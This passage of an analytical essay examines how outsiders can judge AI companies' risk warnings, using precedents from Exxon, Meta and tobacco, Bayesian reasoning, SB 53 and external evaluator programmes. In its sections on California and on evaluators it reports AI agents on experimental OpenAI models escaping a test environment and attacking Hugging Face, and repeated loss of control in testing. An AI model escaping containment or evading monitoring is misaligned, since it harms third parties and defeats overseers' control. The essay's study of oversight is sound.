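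Supran and colleagues compared the forecasts with the temperatures that followed, and counted a forecast as accurate if the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. They did this in two ways, one of which allowed for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate by this standard. On average, the scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists did.

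Exxon's executives sounded very different from its researchers. Fortune (2023) reports that in 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation". Anyone who had examined only Exxon's research would have thought well of the company and missed the problem with what its leaders told the public.

ExxonMobil rejects this account. Its spokesman told Scientific American that the company's understanding of warming had developed along with everyone else's, and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers public. Five of the 12 documents containing forecasts were indeed published papers, so the company did not keep all its work secret. But far more people hear a chief executive's speech than read a journal article, and a company that publishes a finding can still mislead people by contradicting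 it elsewhere.

Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell off oil shares. This calls for some caution about their account of the company's motives. It matters much less for the accuracy of the forecasts, because anyone can compare them with the temperature record.

### Meta's research on its users

Meta's internal research is harder to interpret, partly because some of it was much weaker than the headlines suggested. In September 2021, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described internal presentations from Meta, then called Facebook. On one slide, researchers had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". A month earlier, two senators had asked for the company's research on young people's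 mental health. Facebook sent them a six-page letter without the studies and said confidentiality encouraged frank discussion among its staff.

In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, the company's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), replied that "one in three" meant one in three of the girls who already had problems with body image. Of those girls, 22 percent said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. For each of the survey's 11 other problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had it said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Michigan Public (2021) noted that the most quoted figure came from only about 150 respondents. In its annotated copy of the slides, Facebook added that the method was not fit to "evaluate causal claims".

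These are fair corrections. Secrecy doesn't make a small survey more reliable, though people tend to trust a leaked finding because the company wanted to keep it private. But the company released the two main presentations only after a newspaper had reported on them. If it had published them first, with the same notes, it could have argued much more convincingly that others were misreading its work.

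A later disclosure was more damaging. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) describes Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied the effects of giving up Meta's products. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Lawyers for American school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the result internally as tainted by media coverage, while its staff privately told a senior executive that the result was valid. One employee compared staying silent to the tobacco industry "doing research and knowing cigs were bad".

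An experiment like this can show cause and effect, which Meta said its surveys could not do. This one isn't conclusive, because participants knew they had stopped using Facebook and may have expected to feel better. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed, but a flawed method is a reason to run a better study, and according to the lawyers Meta chose not to. The lawyers selected the passages they quoted, and when Horwitz wrote, Meta was opposing the release of the underlying documents.

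In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety features to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The sum is about 8 percent of its 2025 revenue. The deal ended a trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was expected to testify, without settling whose reading of the research was right. In a separate case, Meta is appealing a Los Angeles jury's verdict that it was to blame for social media addiction (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

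One of Meta's analysts drew a different lesson from the leak. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports his testimony that the company shouldn't release its user research because people will misinterpret it. His concern points to a real problem. A company that never studies harm has no embarrassing findings to leak, so if courts and newspapers treat every worried remark by a researcher as a confession, managers will have good reason to stop the research. Keeping it all secret makes the problem worse, though, because the public then sees only what leaks.

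### Outside researchers with ties to industry

Companies can also influence the academics who might check their work. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes an internal Meta goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media with worse mental health. Most influence of this kind is probably much friendlier.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49 percent had an author who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their employees. Readers could have learned of such a tie from the article itself in only 20 percent. The definition is broad, since writing one paper with a Google employee counts as a tie, and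 a tie doesn't make a finding wrong.

The choice of subject is more revealing, because articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of social media platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't prove that company money caused this. But research on users' mistakes suits a social media company better than research on its design, much as research on exercise suits a snack company better than research on diet.

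There is less evidence of this kind about AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. It counts a paper as industry research if at least one author has an industry affiliation. This is easy to measure but could miss many ties to industry. Only 8 percent of the social media articles had an author employed in the industry, so the same method would have missed most of the articles with ties. It would also miss a professor who hopes to work for Anthropic.

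Counting affiliations also can't show whether companies' findings differ from independent ones. That would take a comparison like the Cochrane review, with many independent studies of the same questions, and outsiders rarely have the access to produce them. Benchmark scores can be compared this way, and outside testers have often measured lower scores than the developers reported.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

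Tobacco companies, Exxon and Meta publicly denied or played down the dangers of their products. Tennessee's attorney general told a jury this year that, despite what Meta's employees had learned from its research, the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. That complaint does not apply to Anthropic, which mentioned human extinction in its prospectus.

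This makes the medical evidence harder to apply. In a drug trial, everyone knows which result the sponsor wants, but an AI company can gain from alarm as well as from reassurance. The research on sponsorship gives good reason to expect AI companies to be selective about the findings they publish, but often no way to predict which findings they will favor. It applies best to findings with no obvious advertising value, such as that a safety filter was off or that a product makes workers less skilled. The allegations that OpenAI's economists found it hard to publish on economic harm mostly concern findings of this kind.

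Outsiders were also better informed about tobacco and oil. Independent scientists had their own evidence on smoking by 1954, and academic climate models were about as good as Exxon's. Meta is a closer parallel to AI because it held the data that outsiders needed. Andrew Przybylski of Oxford told Wells and colleagues that people talked about Instagram as if it were a drug, but "we can't study the active ingredient". Outsiders also can't study AI models that a company uses only in-house.

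These three cases are also not a fair sample. People remember them because damaging documents became public. A company that found a hazard, told its customers and fixed it would leave no scandal for historians to study, so these cases don't show that most company research ends in deception.

The nearest precedents for AI companies' warnings are firms that eventually supported limits on their own products. DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals used in many refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1970s it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered people's health by damaging the ozone layer. It then argued for years that the evidence was too weak. In 1986 it announced its support for international limits. In March 1988, just after a NASA-led panel of scientists reported further ozone loss, it said it would phase the chemicals out.

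Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, acknowledged in 1999 the medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer. It later supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because they thought its advertising restrictions would protect the leading brand. David Sacks has made a very similar charge against Anthropic.

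In both cases, outside scientists had already established the danger, so the public didn't need to rely on the company's word. AI companies are asking people to act much earlier, on evidence that is often confidential and about harms that mostly haven't happened. This difference is in their favour if the warnings are right, but it also makes the warnings much harder to check.

DuPont's promise, a useful comparison for Anthropic's conditional offer to pause, did little for more than a decade because DuPont decided whether the evidence was good enough. This supports Favaro and Clark's view that companies should agree in advance on what would start a pause and who would decide. DuPont's later support for limits on CFCs also shows why a commercial motive is not enough to dismiss a warning. The company expected to sell substitutes, but it was still right that the world should stop using CFCs.

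## How an outside reader can weigh a risk advisory

A company can profit from a warning that is true, so its motive alone doesn't tell readers how far to believe it. A rule from probability theory helps with this. Readers start with how likely they thought the danger was before the company spoke. They then estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. The rule is:

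posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A company then warns about it. The reader guesses that the company would issue this warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it weren't, because warnings also attract attention and staff. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a chance of about 27 percent.

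Now suppose the company instead holds back a profitable model for six months. The reader guesses that it would do this with probability 0.7 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it weren't. The ratio is 7, so the reader's odds rise to 1.75, or about a 64 percent chance that the danger is real. The delay is much stronger evidence than the warning because a company would rarely choose it if the danger weren't real.

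These numbers are invented, and real readers will have to guess their own. Rough guesses are still useful because they help readers see where they disagree. A sceptic who started at 5 percent and used the same ratio of 7 would reach only 27 percent after the delay. She and the first reader agree on how strongly the company's delay counts as evidence, but they started from different estimates.

A ratio of 7 may also be too high for an AI company, because people who already fear AI are more likely to work there. Suppose the company's leaders would believe in the danger with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.4 if it weren't. Even if they would delay a model only if they believed in the danger, the ratio can't exceed 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, which would raise the first reader's estimate from 20 percent to 36 percent. A large sacrifice can remove doubt about the company's sincerity, but the company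 may still be mistaken.

### Several warnings from the same records

In 2026 Anthropic discussed how AI was speeding up its research in the June paper, the August Risk Report and the October prospectus. A reader who gave each document a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplied the ratios would go from 20 percent to 46 percent. After five such documents the reader would reach 65 percent, slightly higher than after the expensive delay.

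Multiplying the three likelihood ratios is a mistake, because it works only if each document adds new evidence. All three drew on the same company's internal records. Once Anthropic had published the first, it would probably have published similar statements later whether or not the danger was real, so the ratio for each later document is close to 1 unless that document contains new data. Press coverage of the June paper adds no evidence.

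A similar warning from OpenAI would add more, because OpenAI has its own models and records. It would still add less than a fully independent warning, since researchers move between OpenAI and Anthropic and read the same papers. When METR reviews Anthropic's data, it checks the company's reasoning but not whether the data are complete. METR's own tests of a model, however, provide new evidence.

### What silence and reassurance convey

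A company's silence is also evidence. The company in the first example would stay silent with probability 0.1 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it weren't. Its silence therefore has a ratio of 0.25 and would lower the reader's estimate from 20 percent to about 6 percent. When a company warns readily, its silence is more informative than its warnings.

The opposite is true of a company that usually hides bad news. If it would warn with probability 0.3 when the danger is real and 0.05 when it isn't, its silence lowers the reader's estimate only from 20 percent to about 16 percent, but a warning raises it to 60 percent. Likewise, a rating of "low risk" means little from a company that would have given it whether or not the danger was real, though it is usually better evidence than silence because someone may later show that it was false.

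Two results from economics explain when people with a stake in a decision can give useful advice about it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied "cheap talk", which is advice that takes no money or effort to give and that the listener can't check. In a standard version of their model, the adviser knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The listener wants to take precautions that match the danger, but the adviser wants them to be 10 points higher.

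The adviser can't credibly give an exact figure. If the listener believed it, the adviser would add 10, and the listener would learn to discount it. At best, the adviser can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 30. The listener responds with precautions of 65 or 15, the middle of each range. If the danger is exactly 30, the adviser wants precautions of 40, which is equally far from both, so the adviser has no reason to lie about which side of 30 the danger is on. If the two disagreed by only 2 points, the adviser could distinguish five ranges. If they disagreed by 25 or more, nothing the adviser said would be informative.

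An adviser's statements therefore become vaguer as the adviser's interests diverge from the listener's. Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low" fit this pattern, although honest uncertainty would produce vague ratings too. Crawford and Sobel also assume that the listener knows which way the adviser is biased, which an AI company's readers often don't.

The other result is about evidence that a company can withhold but can't fake. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that readers should treat silence about such evidence as bad news. Suppose five companies have tested their models for safety and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Readers know that all five ran the test but don't know their scores. If nobody publishes, readers will assume that each company scored the average, 50, so the company with 90 publishes. The average of the rest is now 40, so the companies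 with 70 and 50 publish too. The company with 30 then publishes to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and readers can work out that the last silent company did badly.

This reasoning fails when readers don't know what evidence exists. Suppose five more companies never ran the test, and readers can't tell which ones. Readers expect an untested model to be average, so they would give it 50. If the companies that scored 30 and 10 also say nothing, readers will give each of the seven silent companies about 41, so the company that scored 30 does better by not publishing its score.

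Company research bodies are usually in this second situation, as the dispute over OpenAI's economists showed. Even a rule that only required companies to disclose which tests and studies they had done would make their silence more informative.

### Questions to ask

Few readers will calculate a ratio for every advisory. They can get much of the benefit by asking questions that show whether the company would have written the same thing if the danger weren't real:

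- **Is the claim measured, forecast or argued?** Authors often move from a measurement to a prediction within one paragraph, and the prediction can borrow credibility from the measurement.
- **Is the denominator given?** "We found 60 dangerous conversations" means one thing if the company searched a thousand and another if it searched a hundred million.
- **Who judged the result?** A computer can count lines of code, but someone has to decide whether an answer was good. That may be the company's staff or its own model.
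- **What would the company have published if the result had come out the other way?** If it would have published nothing, the result deserves less weight, even if the study was sound.
- **What did the company do at its own cost?** Cost matters only if the company would have been much less likely to pay it without the danger.
- **Who has checked the claim, and what could they see?** A reviewer who saw only the published text can find errors of logic but not missing data.

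Readers can easily misuse the question about cost. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei listed costly safety measures in his October reply to Nathan Calvin, including supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, applying very strict biological filters, clashing with the Defense Department and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

All of these probably cost Anthropic money, but they are not equally good evidence. A company that wanted to please Washington might also refuse Chinese customers, so that refusal is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Strict biological filters annoy paying scientists, and a company that didn't believe in the danger would have less reason to keep them, although it might still fear lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to accept them in several cases.

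Calvin's own list included $500 billion in computing deals and a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. The draft bill is hard to reconcile with the company's published request that Congress leave much of state law alone, which makes that request weaker evidence of sincerity. Each man chose the items that helped his case, so a reader who multiplied the ratios from only one list would make the same mistake as someone who read only a company's favourable papers.

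### Applying the questions to Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The October study of Anthropic's workforce is a useful test case. In their first key finding, Wilmers and colleagues link the smaller share of junior posts in technical hiring to the rapid growth in AI agents' working hours, which reached six for every hour employees worked.

The hiring share and the agents' hours are measurements. The suggestion that one caused the other is an argument, and "this occurred as" means only that they happened at the same time. Wilmers and colleagues also write in their introduction that Anthropic "could be a leading indicator" for the wider economy, which is a forecast.

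A percentage can fall because its denominator grew. A company that hired 30 juniors among 100 technical staff one year and 40 among 200 the next would report a fall from 30 to 20 percent, even though it hired more juniors. An hour of an agent's work is also not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Someone working with six agents at once reaches the six-to-one ratio whether or not the agents produce anything useful.

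Software can log an agent's hours with little human judgement, but somebody had to decide which jobs counted as junior. That decision could matter if job titles changed while the company was growing.

Anthropic could have published either result on hiring. More junior posts would have suggested that AI creates opportunities for beginners, which is good news for a company that sells AI. Anthropic would have been less keen to report that its own staff hardly used its agents. Selective publication is therefore less likely to explain the hiring figure than the figure for agents' hours.

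Anthropic lost little by publishing the study. Outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis, but they could collect archived copies of public job advertisements and count how many were for junior technical posts. The count wouldn't show whom the company hired, but it could reveal a large error.

The study is good evidence that Anthropic's own hiring has changed, but much weaker evidence that AI is reducing demand for junior technical staff across the economy. If AI were having that wider effect, the same pattern would very likely appear at Anthropic, perhaps with probability 0.9. But the pattern might well appear at a company that uses AI this heavily even if it didn't appear at most employers, perhaps with probability 0.6. The ratio is again 1.5, so a reader who gave the economy-wide claim a 20 percent chance should raise that to about 27 percent.

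Wilmers and colleagues also calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. This key finding is more awkward for the company because it implies that much of the output goes unread. A company interested only in advertising might have left it out.

### What California can check

Readers can answer some of these questions only with help from people who have legal powers or inside access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is useful partly because it lets the public know that certain evidence must exist. With each new model, a large frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also review its safety framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

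The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and security. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, the company must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, where it can do so safely, and keep the unredacted original for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the company removed information because it was dangerous or only because it was embarrassing.

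Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. According to the text in AGORA, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

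The public will see little of what the state receives, because California's public records law exempts both the incident reports and the confidential summaries about internal models that companies normally submit every three months. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but with the details anonymised and combined. Readers therefore have to trust state officials to compare a company's private summaries with its public statements.

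The ban on false statements may discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that a company's safest course may be to avoid the subject entirely. That worry is reasonable for interviews and essays, where companies can legally stay silent, but it applies less to the assessments that large developers must publish.

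California law protects somewhat more whistleblowers than SB 53's definition of "covered employees" suggests. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the state's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An economist at the Anthropic Institute would therefore be protected if they reported such a statement. Only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Contractors have neither protection. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee can also sue for damages.

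Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the changes, which included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the staff protections.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during testing, but for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint's cover page cites general laws on unfair competition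 and nuisance.

These are allegations, and a court may reject them. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, a number readers could not have found themselves. Most of those cases probably fall outside SB 53's reporting rule, because there is no sign that anyone was injured. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, so even a prosecutor can struggle to find out what a company knows.

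### Europe's code and government testers

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to hire any. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that could pose "systemic risk", in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could become a large loophole while there are so few evaluators.

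The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send detailed reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office, but they publish summaries only when this helps to assess or reduce the risk. Officials can therefore check much more than readers can. The code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it offers little help in judging a warning about jobs.

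Government testing institutes can measure a model's abilities themselves, as Britain's did with Mythos Preview. Their work is especially valuable because they have no AI to sell. Germany has now set up its own institute, according to LawAI. But Britain's institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, and testing a finished model can't reveal what happened while the company was training it or using it in-house.

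The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a tester who sees only the model can't check, such as whether monitoring covers every system.

### Evaluators inside the companies

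After the attack, companies began to promise outsiders much deeper access. Sam Altman pledged in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic had made a similar promise, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly better than it is, because a bank can't choose its regulator or send it away.

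On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agreed, describing its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
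|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026, with staff OpenAI has approved |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many past transcripts |
| Company's power over the report | Can redact agreed categories but can't block publication | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions and bars results about internal-only models |

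Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish what it finds about that model. Its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This could help the committee, but it leaves the public uninformed about the systems outsiders know least about.

Apollo's access to staff is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that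 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps gossip out of the findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the most candid evidence. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's freedom to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will likewise report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

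These rights are useful because they let readers know that evidence exists even when its contents stay secret. A refusal to disclose it then starts to look like bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts. Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR may also tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but for other findings it mostly lets the company announce the problem and its solution on the same day.

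Embedded evaluators work best when a company has made a specific claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims one by one. An evaluator could check a statement such as "no model has tried to escape monitoring during internal use" against the company's logs, but could do much less with "we take safety seriously". Evaluators can't check records they aren't shown. None of these programmes covers research on jobs.

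Access also doesn't guarantee an answer. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

### Access to data and advance registration

Economists and social scientists need access to a company's data more than they need to work there. Since October 2025, rules under the EU's Digital Services Act have let approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Training frontier models doesn't by itself bring an AI developer under these rules, but legislators could write a similar rule for chatbot records. Researchers could then check how Claude labels conversations in the Economic Index or look for harms that the company hadn't studied, although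 they still couldn't use those records to count lost jobs.

In advance registration, researchers publicly record a study's question and method before they know the result, so that others can notice if no paper follows. Medical journals began to require registration for clinical trials in 2005, and US law has required it for many trials since 2007.

Some evidence suggests that registration changes what gets reported. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit from the treatment, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole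 difference. But since these trials had public funding, the drop suggests that researchers can be tempted to pick favourable outcomes even when no company is funding them.

The Anthropic Institute could easily register a survey before sending it out, or promise to repeat its next-step test on every new model and publish all the results. Registration is much less reliable for studies of usage logs, because the company already has the data and could check the results before registering the study.

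Companies may object that a public register would tell competitors what they were working on. They could avoid this by publishing only a hash of each study's plan, as Anthropic did with its reports of software flaws. Readers wouldn't learn what the studies were about until later, but they could count how many a company had started and how many it had never published.
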